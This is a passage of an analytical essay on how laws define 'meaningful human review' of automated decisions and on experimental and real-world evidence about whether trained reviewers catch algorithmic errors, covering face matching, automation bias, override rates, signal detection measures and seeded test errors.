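American bills call for "significant oversight", "meaningful review" and "affirmative review", according to Khan. Sargeant and colleagues criticize the British test as vague, then recommend "active, recorded human review". An auditor can check whether a review was recorded, but deciding whether it was active raises much the same questions as deciding whether it was meaningful.

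The debate over weapons followed the same pattern. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed that operators should make informed decisions, have sufficient information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and be properly trained. Crootof predicted that governments would stop arguing about "meaningful" and start arguing about "informed", "sufficient" and "proper". She still considered this an improvement, because they would at least be arguing about something more specific.

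Replacing "meaningful" with another term is useful if the new term settles a case that the old one left open. "Genuine" settles almost nothing, because everyone already agreed that a sham review was not meaningful. Colorado's "primary evidence" settles more, because a reviewer who reads only the score has clearly failed to consider any. A legislature can keep replacing open terms with narrower ones until an inspector can observe whether the requirement is met, or it can stop earlier and leave the rest to a judge.

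### The case for stopping early

The usual argument for standards is that courts make them more precise over time. Drivers have to take "reasonable" care, for example, and more than a century of judgments has established much of what that means. Courts can also correct themselves. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that a driver who could not tell whether a train was dangerously near had to stop and, if necessary, get out and look. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), the Court retreated from this rule because getting out would often be useless and sometimes dangerous. If the rule had been in a statute, the legislature would have had to amend it.

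A minimum review time would be open to similar objections. If Washington required two minutes for each match, the official with 420 matches would need fourteen hours instead of seven, but she could spend most of the extra time answering email. The agency would pay twice as much for the reviews without correcting any more errors.

The variety of technologies is another reason to avoid detailed rules. A rule about comparing two photographs would be of little use for software that assesses a tenant's payment history. Crootof and colleagues generally prefer flexible rules for algorithms, but they think that successfully adding a human to an algorithmic system may require detailed regulation.

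A legislature works out most of what a rule requires once, before anyone applies it, whereas a court has to work out what a standard requires in each dispute. Rules are therefore attractive where many similar cases arise. The 2,100 matches at the benefits office fit that description fairly well, but a general law on automated decisions also covers very different cases, from loans to dismissals. This suggests leaving the general statute open and writing more precise rules for particular uses, such as detecting benefit fraud.

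### Whether anyone will bring the cases

The argument from "reasonable" care assumes that people will bring cases. Someone hit by a car knows that it happened and usually has some idea who was driving. The woman at the benefits office receives a letter refusing her claim. To challenge the review, she would have to find out that software had matched her face with another woman's, that an official was supposed to check the match, and that the official had spent only a minute on it. The agency would hold any records showing this.

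Even an applicant who knows all this may be unable to take it to court. Washington's chapter gives her no right to sue, and a tenant in Colorado depends on the Attorney General to enforce the law. Courts cannot develop a standard if nobody can bring them cases.

The cases that reach an authority may not be the most instructive. The Dutch authority's finding that nobody had reviewed Uber's decisions is little help in judging whether an official who looked at each match for a minute reviewed it meaningfully. The difficult cases are those with some human involvement, and these are also the hardest for an outsider to detect.

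Courts may also give a standard the wrong content. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk that an offender will commit another crime, when sentencing, as long as the score was not the sole basis for the sentence and judges exercised independent judgment. The court also required five written warnings to accompany each report, which a clerk can fully satisfy by attaching a page. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that these warnings make judges more skeptical, because judges have limited ability to evaluate such tools and are influenced by the score once they have seen it.

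This reply is strongest where a standard depends on private lawsuits. A regulator that can inspect organizations without waiting for a complaint can clarify what a standard requires without lawsuits. The ICO did this when it looked at how managers treated candidates with low scores, which no rejected candidate could have seen from her own case. The argument for leaving "meaningful" open is therefore much stronger in Britain, where a regulator is writing guidance and examining employers' practices, than in Washington, where the chapter doesn't assign anyone to do this.

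### The same argument about weapons

Diplomats have been arguing since 2014 about a similar phrase, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, used it that year in a briefing paper for a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box* describes how the phrase quickly gained support among people with differing views, unlike calls to ban the weapons in advance.

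The vagueness of "meaningful human control" helped it gain support. Crootof imagines three governments that could all endorse the phrase. One takes it to mean that a person must approve every action of a weapon, another would let a person watch and veto, and a third considers the original programming to be enough control. International law depends on consent, and Crootof argues that governments often find it easier to agree on a principle first and work out its content later. They agreed on a right to life this way despite disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. Several governments nevertheless objected that "meaningful human control" was too vague and subjective to add anything.

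Agreement on the phrase did not quickly produce a treaty. When the Austrian government later held a conference in Vienna with representatives from over 140 countries, the participants were still hoping for a binding agreement. *Magnifying human confusion*, from CERL, a center for ethics and law at the University of Pennsylvania, reports that human control was a theme of the conference from the keynote address to the final statement.

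A national legislature has less need for this kind of vagueness, because a majority can adopt a definition that the minority rejects. Vagueness also does more damage in national law, because a benefits applicant cannot negotiate what counts as a review of her claim, whereas a government that dislikes how others interpret a principle can return to the negotiations.

Crootof proposes leaving the phrase open but setting a minimum requirement, so that nobody can use it to weaken existing protections. However human control is defined, attacks would still have to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. A law on automated decisions could set a similar minimum. It might specify that approving an output without opening the file never counts as review, and let courts and regulators decide which more careful reviews count.

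Philosophers have tried to provide the missing theory. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from work on free will that links people's responsibility for an action to the kind of control they had over it. They argue that a person can be present without having control, since she may lack the information or options to influence what matters. Even a real causal contribution does not give her control if she cannot respond appropriately or does not understand what the system can do.

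"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. Under the "tracking" condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, an outcome must always be traceable to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system.

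If the benefits office refuses the woman whose twin draws the benefit legitimately, its process fails the tracking condition because an obviously relevant fact made no difference to the result, even if the official spent an hour comparing the photographs. Tracing might lead to whoever set the threshold rather than to the official, if that person understood what the threshold would do.

The account explains well why a diligent reviewer may not be enough, but it does not define a meaningful review. An office could in principle meet both conditions without anyone reviewing individual cases, if its process responded to the right facts and somebody understood and answered for it. People will also disagree about which reasons and facts are "relevant", a term the account depends on. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) set out to resolve a further ambiguity in the account,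 and describes the purpose of such control as avoiding situations in which nobody is responsible. Philosophers with one main purpose in mind have an easier task than a legislature that wants the same official to ensure accuracy, provide a hearing and take the blame.

### What better drafting could settle

The confusion of purposes is the easiest to remove. A legislature that wants several things from review can write a separate duty for each. For example, one clause could give the applicant a hearing and another could require the agency to look for errors. This may be politically awkward, because supporters who agreed on "meaningful review" might discover that they wanted different things. These duties could still compete for the official's time, but an agency could not claim to have met one by performing another.

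Drafting can also reduce much of the gap between a reviewer's formal authority to override a decision and their practical freedom to do so. A statute can prohibit quotas that make overrides impossible, or require that overturning a match take no more paperwork than approving one. It can do little about informal pressure, such as a manager's visible disapproval when a reviewer overrides the system.

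Some of what makes review meaningful is a matter of degree, so any minimum that legislators set for a particular kind of decision will be a compromise, too strict for some cases and too lenient for others. Definitions can narrow open-ended terms, but somebody will still have to judge whether a reviewer took the evidence seriously.

However "meaningful" is defined, one approved case cannot show what the reviewer would have done with a different one. The legislature can only change what the agency has to prove. It could require the agency to show how many false matches officials catch when working under the same conditions, rather than whether the official really considered this woman's match. The agency could meet that requirement with evidence, but the woman would still not know for certain whether anyone had thought about her case.

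## Do trained reviewers with authority catch the machine's mistakes?

In most experiments, people with full power to reject a system's output accepted many of its errors and rejected many correct outputs. Short training courses did not measurably improve their accuracy. Forensic face examiners did better, as did child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania, who could see evidence independent of the software's score. Most of the research concerns faces, and none of the studies below tested reviewers working under a statutory definition of meaningful review.

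### Passport officers and candidate lists

The Australian Passport Office does almost the same job as the benefits office in the earlier example. Its software compares an applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders to find people applying under a second name. It lists possible matches, and an officer decides whether any of them is the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of 24 of these officers, who normally checked about 60 such lists a day, on a version of this task.

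Each officer saw 180 lists of eight faces and had 18 seconds for each list. The photographs were real, and the office's own software had picked the similar faces from a database of more than a million. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant, so answering "not there" every time would have scored 50 percent, though it would never have caught a fraud. The officers got 48.1 percent of the lists right, and an untrained comparison group of students and members of the public got 47.6 percent.

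The officers had worked at the office for between two months and 26 years, and experience made no measurable difference to their accuracy. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport staff compared photographs with people standing in front of them. They accepted 14 percent of the "fraudulent" photographs, and again neither length of service nor training explained who did well.

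The 2015 study also included seven facial examiners, specialists who investigate the applications that other officers flag, and they scored 69.1 percent. Their advantage was that they picked out the wrong person less often, which is the error that would hurt an innocent benefits applicant. When the applicant's older photograph was in the list, they overlooked it about as often as everyone else. The group was small, and White and colleagues could not tell whether the job had made the examiners good at comparing faces or people already good at it had ended up in the job.

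A larger comparison supports the finding that some professionals are much better than the public. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested an international group of forensic examiners, "reviewers" and super-recognizers on difficult pairs of photographs. The examiners write forensic reports for courts, while the reviewers make quicker decisions, for instance on visa applications (UNSW, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018). Super-recognizers are people with a natural talent for faces. All three groups beat students and fingerprint examiners, although Phillips and colleagues found that individual scores varied widely.

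The reviewers in that study did well, but the Australian officers with a similar job title did no better than the public. So an agency can learn little from a job title about how well a particular person will do.

### What training adds

Washington, New York and Colorado include training in their definitions. Governments already train many people to compare faces. In *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) checked whether the courses improve accuracy. They first read the materials for eleven courses, most of them from police, passport, border and intelligence agencies. Fewer than half covered the difficulty of the task, and only two covered studies of how often people get it wrong.

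They then tested people before and after four of the courses, alongside control groups who took other training.

- Two one-hour online courses, tested on 60 students, produced no improvement.
- A half-day course for 204 staff at an Australian government agency, who had done such work for seven years on average, also produced none.
- A three-day course for 32 British police officers and civilian staff produced small gains on a standard test with good photographs. On a test that resembled their casework, such as comparing a mugshot with a frame from a security camera, they scored 72 percent after the course. The untrained control group scored 71 percent.

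After the half-day course, 93 percent of the trainees believed they had improved. This is a problem for a law that counts training as evidence of competence, because an official may finish a course more confident but no more accurate.

These courses taught people how to compare faces, whereas Washington requires training about the system, including its limitations. Towler and colleagues did not test that kind of training, so the failure of the courses doesn't show that Washington's training would fail.

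Selecting reviewers for ability may improve accuracy more than training them. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compared super-recognizers with forensic examiners. On a test modeled on the passport officers' task, seven super-recognizers scored 76 percent, while examiners had scored 69 percent and students 46 percent. With only seven super-recognizers, their lead over the examiners could be chance. But individual scores among the Australian passport staff ranged from 20 to 85 percent, and White and colleagues suggested that agencies use tests to select staff, which would cost little. No American definition requires such testing. Under Washington's, reviewers must attend a course, but their test scores would not affect whether they qualify.

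Feedback is another plausible reason for the examiners' success. Senior colleagues mentor them and tell them when they are wrong. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, recommends practice with feedback on both forged documents and impostors. An official at a benefits office gets very little feedback. If the official refuses a claimant because of a false match and the claimant doesn't appeal, the official never finds out about the mistake.

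### Seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer usually sees the system's answer before or while she forms her own. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how this affects people's judgment. They showed 376 volunteers in Maryland twelve pairs of similar-looking faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers said came from a computer or from a human, depending on the group. Each pair carried each label for half of the volunteers who saw labels, so the labels were correct half the time.

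| Label | Different people wrongly judged to be the same | Same person correctly recognized |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| No label | 19% | 70% |

At these rates, officials who saw "same person" beside each of the benefits office's 2,000 false matches would accept 500, compared with 380 if they saw no label. The extra 120 is a rough figure because the study had stronger evidence for a difference between the two labels than for a difference between a label and no label. Even when the label endorsed the false matches, the volunteers rejected three-quarters of them, which is much less alarming than an official approving all 420 matches in a shift.

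The label could have caused errors in either of two ways. It could have distracted the volunteers from the faces, making them worse at telling people apart. Fysh and Bindemann (2018) proposed this explanation in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, where participants followed such labels despite instructions to ignore them. Or the volunteers could have seen the faces just as well but required less resemblance before they answered "same".

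Howard and colleagues separated the two with signal detection theory, a standard method for analyzing judgments of this kind. Let *H* be the share of true matches that people accept and *F* the share of false matches they accept, and let *z* convert each share into a position on the normal curve. Their ability to tell the pairs apart is then

*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

and their criterion, or how much resemblance they demand, is

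*c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]*.

The volunteers told matching faces from non-matching ones about equally well under both labels. Their *d′* was 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", a difference small enough to be chance. But the label changed how much resemblance they needed to judge two faces to be the same person. Their criterion moved from 0.05 to 0.27, a change unlikely to be chance.

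This is a problem for any definition that relies on attention. An official can study both photographs closely and still lean toward the system's answer. Distrusting the source does not seem to prevent this either. The volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's, yet a label swayed them equally whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people rely on the algorithm more when masks make the faces harder to compare.

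One remedy would be to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the system's, which none of the American definitions requires. Hua, Hancock and Carragher used this order in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025). Their 129 participants, ordinary American residents recruited online, judged 78 pairs of faces. After each judgment, they saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and could change their own. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

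The participants were right 65.3 percent of the time on their own and 78.9 percent after seeing the system's answers. They switched from a wrong answer to the system's correct one 1,513 times. They also switched from a correct answer to the system's wrong one 138 times, despite having committed to their own answer first. They followed the system's errors most often when they had been guessing, a third of the time, compared with about 7 percent when they had been "definitely" sure.

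They would still have done better by accepting every answer the system gave. Of roughly 2,100 wrong final answers, at least 1,300 came on pairs that the system had got right. Reviewers like these would make the system less accurate, because they too often overrule it when it is right. The result might be less bad in an office. In the study, the faces had disappeared from the screen by the time the system's answer came up, so a participant who learned that her answer differed from the system's could not take a second look.

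People and software can do better together if their judgments are made independently and then combined. Howard and colleagues point to the gains that Phillips and colleagues obtained this way, and Hua and colleagues report that such combinations can outperform both the person and the system. But if an agency averaged an official's rating with the software's, the official would have no authority to change the result, so the arrangement would fail Washington's definition and probably Colorado's and California's.

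### More time

Very short viewing times reduce accuracy. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were right about 60 percent of the time after seeing two faces for a fifth of a second and nearly 90 percent of the time after two seconds, with no further improvement when time was unlimited. In their own experiment, participants saw each pair for two, five or ten seconds, and their final accuracy with the system's help was 77.6, 79.3 and 79.8 percent, respectively.

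People changed their answers to agree with the system more often when they had less time. Hua and colleagues had expected hurried participants to accept more of its errors as well. On the pairs the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44 percent of its starting level with two seconds and by 31 percent with ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

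The volunteers in Maryland had no time limit, but the labels still swayed them. Most took no more than about a minute per pair, close to the 60 seconds the official in the earlier example spent on each match. Facial examiners seem to make better use of time. White and colleagues note that the examiners' advantage over students is clearest when both can look for longer, presumably because examiners have a method for comparing faces feature by feature. A minimum review time might therefore help an agency that employs examiners but do little for one that employs clerks.

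Participants in all of these experiments got more time with the same two photographs. The official at the benefits office would need her extra minutes to check the address history, which no participant had. The experiments therefore don't show whether ten minutes with a whole file would be better than one.

### Authority to overrule

Every statutory definition requires the reviewer to have authority, and participants in experiments usually have it in full because their answers are final. The passport officers and volunteers made their mistakes even though no manager could overrule them and they didn't have to justify their answers in writing. Authority may well be necessary for correcting errors, but it was not enough in these experiments.

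The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied authority in hiring and lending, where the worry is discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under time pressure or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well or paid back a lot.

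About a third of the professionals chose without recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favored men. The rest saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

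The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, partly because Italians and Germans tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality and overrode fair recommendations to choose them. A company that removes bias from its software may therefore reintroduce some of it by letting recruiters override the software freely.

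An earlier account by the Centre's policy unit, EU Policy Lab (2024), emphasized that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". This is compatible with the main result, because people can give two systems the same small weight, but it changes the remedy. Warnings against automation bias are meant for people who defer too much, and they would not help with a recruiter who follows her own prejudices instead of the software's.

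The payments make the results harder to interpret. Participants earned money for picking strong performers but not for being fair, and the generic system predicted performance somewhat better in the researchers' tests, so someone who noticed the discrimination still had a financial reason to go along with it. But many employers reward recruiters in much the same way, and in later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

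HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar, later experiment by University of Washington researchers, who used simulated recommendations. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The candidates' names and affiliations signaled their race. Because the qualified candidates had equal credentials, participants could have ignored the advice without choosing weaker candidates, but their choices came to resemble the bias in the advice.

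### Arrests after someone had checked

Several wrongful arrests followed a match that at least one person had examined. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop. According to the lawsuit he later brought with the American Civil Liberties Union, an analyst with the state police had searched for a face from the shop's security video and passed on his old driver's license photograph as a lead. The analyst's report warned that it was not a positive identification. Detectives then put the photograph in a lineup, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody.

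Three people had looked at his face or handled the match before the arrest, and each later check depended on the first. When Detroit settled the case in 2024, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition result or on a lineup that directly follows one.

In February 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a match and a lineup. She was eight months pregnant, but according to her lawsuit, the woman in the security video was not visibly pregnant. The New York Times reported in 2025 that police in New York had arrested Trevis Williams after a match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In both cases the police had information that should have made them doubt the match, and they needed no skill at comparing faces to use it.

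These cases show that review can fail badly even when the stakes are high and the reviewers are professionals, but not how often it fails, because the public record contains only the failures. When a detective rejects a false match, nobody is arrested and no newspaper reports it.

### Forty clinicians and a knee scan

People often cite a finding from a medical study by Wang and colleagues (2023) against human oversight. In this randomized crossover study, 40 clinicians checked MRI scans for a torn knee ligament, each working both with and without AI help. Of the errors they made with AI help, 45.5 percent were attributable to automation bias. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, uses this finding to argue that the AI Act's duty to stay aware of automation bias can fail in practice.

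That percentage describes only the errors that remained, which were few. Wang and colleagues reported that accuracy rose from about 87 percent without the AI to about 96 percent with it. The clinicians therefore made about 13 errors per 100 scans on their own and about 4 with the AI. Fewer than two of those 4 came from following the AI, so it prevented far more errors than it caused.

The study is good evidence that the software helped the clinicians. A law that requires human review depends on the clinicians helping the software, and the 45.5 percent figure doesn't establish that either. To find out, we would need to know how many of the AI's errors the clinicians saw and how many of those they corrected. In the face experiment by Hua and colleagues, people did not improve on the system. Its advice made them more accurate, but never as accurate as the system alone.

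Average accuracy may be too strict a test of a reviewer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes oversight that detects errors from the more demanding case where a person and a system together outperform either alone. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the software on ten minor claims and stops one innocent family from losing its food assistance lowers average accuracy, but many people would still want her there. Their view holds only if her errors do less harm than the ones she catches, which is more likely if a wrong override only sends a claim for a second look.

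### The child-welfare workers who did catch errors

The best evidence for human review comes from real work. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the child abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports to investigate with the help of a tool that gives each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong values for some of its inputs, so workers saw miscalculated scores. This let the researchers study how professionals making real decisions handled known errors, which experimenters normally have to create.

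The workers followed the tool's recommendation less often when the score was wrong than when it was right, even where overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

This pattern alone would prove little about review. A worker who never looked at the score would also "disagree" with wrong scores more often, because correct scores reflect the same facts about the family that she can see for herself. But the researchers first showed that decisions changed after the county introduced the tool, which means that workers were paying it some attention. The study also counted a score as "wrong" only if it differed from what the tool would have produced with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be mistaken about a child, and the study does not show that workers would notice that.

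The hotline workers had several advantages that the volunteers and passport officers lacked. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, so they had evidence that the fault had not affected. Their job predated the tool, and they had made such decisions without it. The records could also expose the mistakes, such as a high score for a family with little in its file. The study did not vary these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

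Separate evidence seems the most likely explanation, because the face studies show what happens without it. A person who compares two photographs has the same material as the software. Howard and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms may have trouble with the same features, which would make some of the algorithm's errors hard for anyone to see. Two women whom the software confuses will often look alike to the official too, but the address history is evidence that doesn't depend on their faces.

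If that is right, Colorado's requirement to consider "primary evidence" is more valuable than any requirement in Washington's definition. But relying on it alone would be a mistake, because reviewers don't always use the evidence they have. The detectives in New York had a description of the suspect's height, and the hiring managers whom the UK regulator studied could open every applicant's answers with one click but often didn't.

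### From the laboratory to the office

Officials who work under Washington's or Colorado's definition may catch more or fewer mistakes than most of these participants did. They may take more care than volunteers, since a real person could lose food assistance if they get it wrong. But they work seven-hour shifts, while the passport officers were tested for about 40 minutes with breaks and had no manager pressing them to clear a queue.

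How often the machine is wrong also matters, and experiments rarely match the error rate in real work. White and colleagues put the applicant's older photograph in half of their lists because they had limited time with the officers. They cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, and warn that officers may do substantially worse in practice because people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a 2024 experiment, found that software could help people notice rare impostors but could also bias them.

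At the benefits office, by contrast, most matches are false, so an official who learned from experience would come to expect false matches. She might catch nearly all of them but overlook some of the real frauds. With better software, she might see one false match a month, and she would then have good reason to trust the system even when it matched the wrong person.

Nobody has compared officials who have both training and authority with similar officials who lack one of them, using real cases with known errors. That comparison would show what a statutory definition adds. Gaube and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". Legislators in several states and countries have nevertheless had to specify them.

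## What measurements can tell review from rubber-stamping?

The most direct test is to give reviewers outputs that the tester knows to be right or wrong, and count how many of each they change. Override counts and review times are easier to collect because software can log them. They can help identify a reviewer who does nothing, but they aren't evidence that a reviewer corrects errors.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

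The override rate is the share of all outputs that a reviewer changes. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests monitoring it as a starting point for further investigation.

Suppose software sorts 10,000 benefit claims into "pay" and "refuse" and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewer A reads the files and changes 150 of the wrong outputs and 50 of the right ones. Reviewer B reads none of the files and changes 200 outputs at random, on average 10 wrong ones and 190 right ones.

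| Illustrative figures | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs changed (of 500) | 150 | 10 |
| Right outputs changed (of 9,500) | 50 | 190 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 2% |
| False override rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Errors remaining | 400 | 680 |

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer changes, and the false override rate is the share of right outputs she changes. Without review, 500 errors would remain. Reviewer A reduces that number by 100 and reviewer B increases it by 180, but their override rates are the same, so an inspector who saw only that rate could not tell them apart.

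When the output is a simple yes or no, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if more than half of her overrides are correct. Reviewer A is correct in 75 percent of her overrides, and reviewer B in 5 percent. An agency can measure this share by rechecking 200 overrides instead of 10,000 claims. But the recheck would miss the errors that the reviewer let through, so someone whose only override all year was correct would score 100 percent.

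The override rate is more useful if the agency also knows how often the software errs. Both reviewers changed 2 percent of the outputs when 5 percent were wrong, so neither can have caught more than 40 percent of the errors. This kind of calculation can't show that a reviewer caught any errors, because the outputs she changed may all have been correct.

Frequent agreement with software is weak evidence of automation bias if nobody knows how often the software errs. British police officers in Durham frequently followed the recommendations of HART, a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls this a "classic case" of automation bias. But officers who assessed each suspect carefully would also have agreed often with a reasonably accurate tool.

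### Skill and caution

A catch rate can mislead too, because a reviewer who changed every output would catch every error. An inspector has to read it together with the false override rate. Signal detection theory, which Howard and colleagues applied to their face-matching volunteers, combines the two into a measure of how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones:

*d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false override rate)*

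As before, *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For Reviewer A, *z*(0.30) is −0.52 and *z*(0.0053) is −2.56, so *d′* is about 2.0. For Reviewer B, the two rates are equal, so *d′* is 0. If each reviewer saw one wrong output and one right output side by side, the theory predicts that A would pick out the wrong one about 92 percent of the time and B half the time.

A catches only 30 percent of the errors despite this skill, because she overrides the software only when the evidence against it is strong. Suppose Reviewer C is equally skilled but less cautious. She catches 70 percent of the errors but also changes about 620 correct outputs, which leaves about 770 errors in total, more than there would be with no review. A's caution is close to ideal for keeping the total down, since no reviewer with her *d′* could expect to leave fewer than about 398 errors. To do much better,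 she would need more skill or better evidence, such as the claimants' address histories.

This comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which can reverse the ranking. If changing a right output does one unit of harm and leaving a wrong one in place does ten, the total harm is 5,000 units without review, 3,550 with A and 2,120 with C, so C is now the better reviewer. An agency has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can say whether a catch rate of 30 percent is good enough.

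### Time, opened files and written reasons

A very short review time can show that an official did not read the case carefully, since nobody can compare two address histories in three seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence of careful reading, because the official may have just waited. The Dutch Data Protection Authority rejects any ideal time per case because the right length depends on the context. It suggests having reviewers go through the process several times to find out how long they typically need.

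Average review time can hide cursory reviews. If a hiring manager spends ten minutes on each of 80 applications and five seconds on each of the other 220, her average is nearly three minutes per application. An auditor would have to separate the times by the software's rating to see that she spent only five seconds before rejecting each candidate it had rated red.

A log of the documents the reviewer opened would show the same thing more directly. If she never opened an application, she did not read it, but she may also have opened some without reading them.

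An inspector can learn more from written reasons. In *Human review*, a list of control measures for organizations that use AI, the ICO expects them to log each override and the reasons for it. But a log that requires reasons only for overrides discourages reviewers from overriding. Something similar happened in Poland, where software sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019 and advisers could correct its results. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a handbook told advisers that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that they would have to "explain themselves". They rarely overrode the software. The EDPS reports that some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. The low override rate is therefore weak evidence that advisers thought the software was right.

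An agency could reduce this imbalance by also asking reviewers to give reasons for a random sample of their approvals. The ICO comes close to this in another measure, where it asks organizations to log reviewers' decisions and the considerations behind them.

### Rechecking real decisions

An agency can estimate a catch rate from real work by having better-informed officials recheck some of the decisions. In the example of Reviewer A, suppose they recheck all 200 of her overrides and find that 150 were correct. They also recheck a random 560 of the 9,800 outputs she approved and find 20 errors. Scaled up to all her approvals, that is an estimated 350 missed errors. She therefore caught about 150 of 500 errors, or 30 percent. Because the sample contained only 20 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 41 percent.

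The people who recheck the decisions need evidence that A did not have, or they may repeat her mistakes. They also should not know what she decided.

It takes less work to record when each error is found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for work that AI systems produce inside technology companies. For each output, the company would record whether a person reviewed it and whether any defects were found during review, after review but before use, or only in use. It would also report how severe the defects were and how long they took to find.

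This works well for software that crashes when it is faulty, but a benefits office would have to rely largely on complaints and appeals. Suppose its officials catch 30 false matches, and appeals reveal another 20 that they missed. Their catch rate appears to be 60 percent. If only one in ten wrongly refused claimants appealed, the officials missed 200, and the true rate is 13 percent. A complicated appeal form would therefore raise the apparent catch rate by discouraging appeals.

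### Bombs that exist only on the screen

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed among real cases to see whether the reviewer notices it. The Dutch authority and the ICO call this "mystery shopping". The best-established example comes from airport security, where screeners examine X-ray images of bags. Real bombs are extremely rare, so many airports use software that inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Many countries require this practice (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

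Screeners at one European airport found 88 percent of the inserted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues then asked 51 of the airport's screeners to rate 600 of the images for realism. The researchers had deliberately oversampled missed threats, and after adjusting for this, they found that 34 percent of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. In some flawed images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. An implausible scene might show a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. These problems were much more common when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray than in a bag.

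A screener who learns to spot the flaws in test images can score well without being good at finding real weapons. She may even start looking for signs of a test instead of a bomb. The 88 percent may therefore overstate how many real threats the screeners would find, although most of the images looked realistic to them.

A benefits office would face a similar problem if it seeded only obvious mismatches, such as a woman paired with a bearded man. Catching one shows that the official looked, but not that she can tell two similar women apart. The office could make the test harder by reusing the software's past mistakes, such as false matches found on appeal. It could also measure how hard each seeded error is to catch by calculating how often officials miss it, as Riz à Porta and colleagues did for screeners and stored threats over a year.

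A formula from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a paper about AI models that build and test software, can help check whether seeded errors resemble real ones. It divides a tester's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. If an official at the benefits office misses 60 percent of the software's own false matches but only 20 percent of the seeded ones, the ratio is 3. Ghanem would take this as a sign that the official and the software have the same blind spots, but it could equally mean that the seeded errors were too easy. Either way, the office should not use the seeded result to estimate how many real errors she catches.

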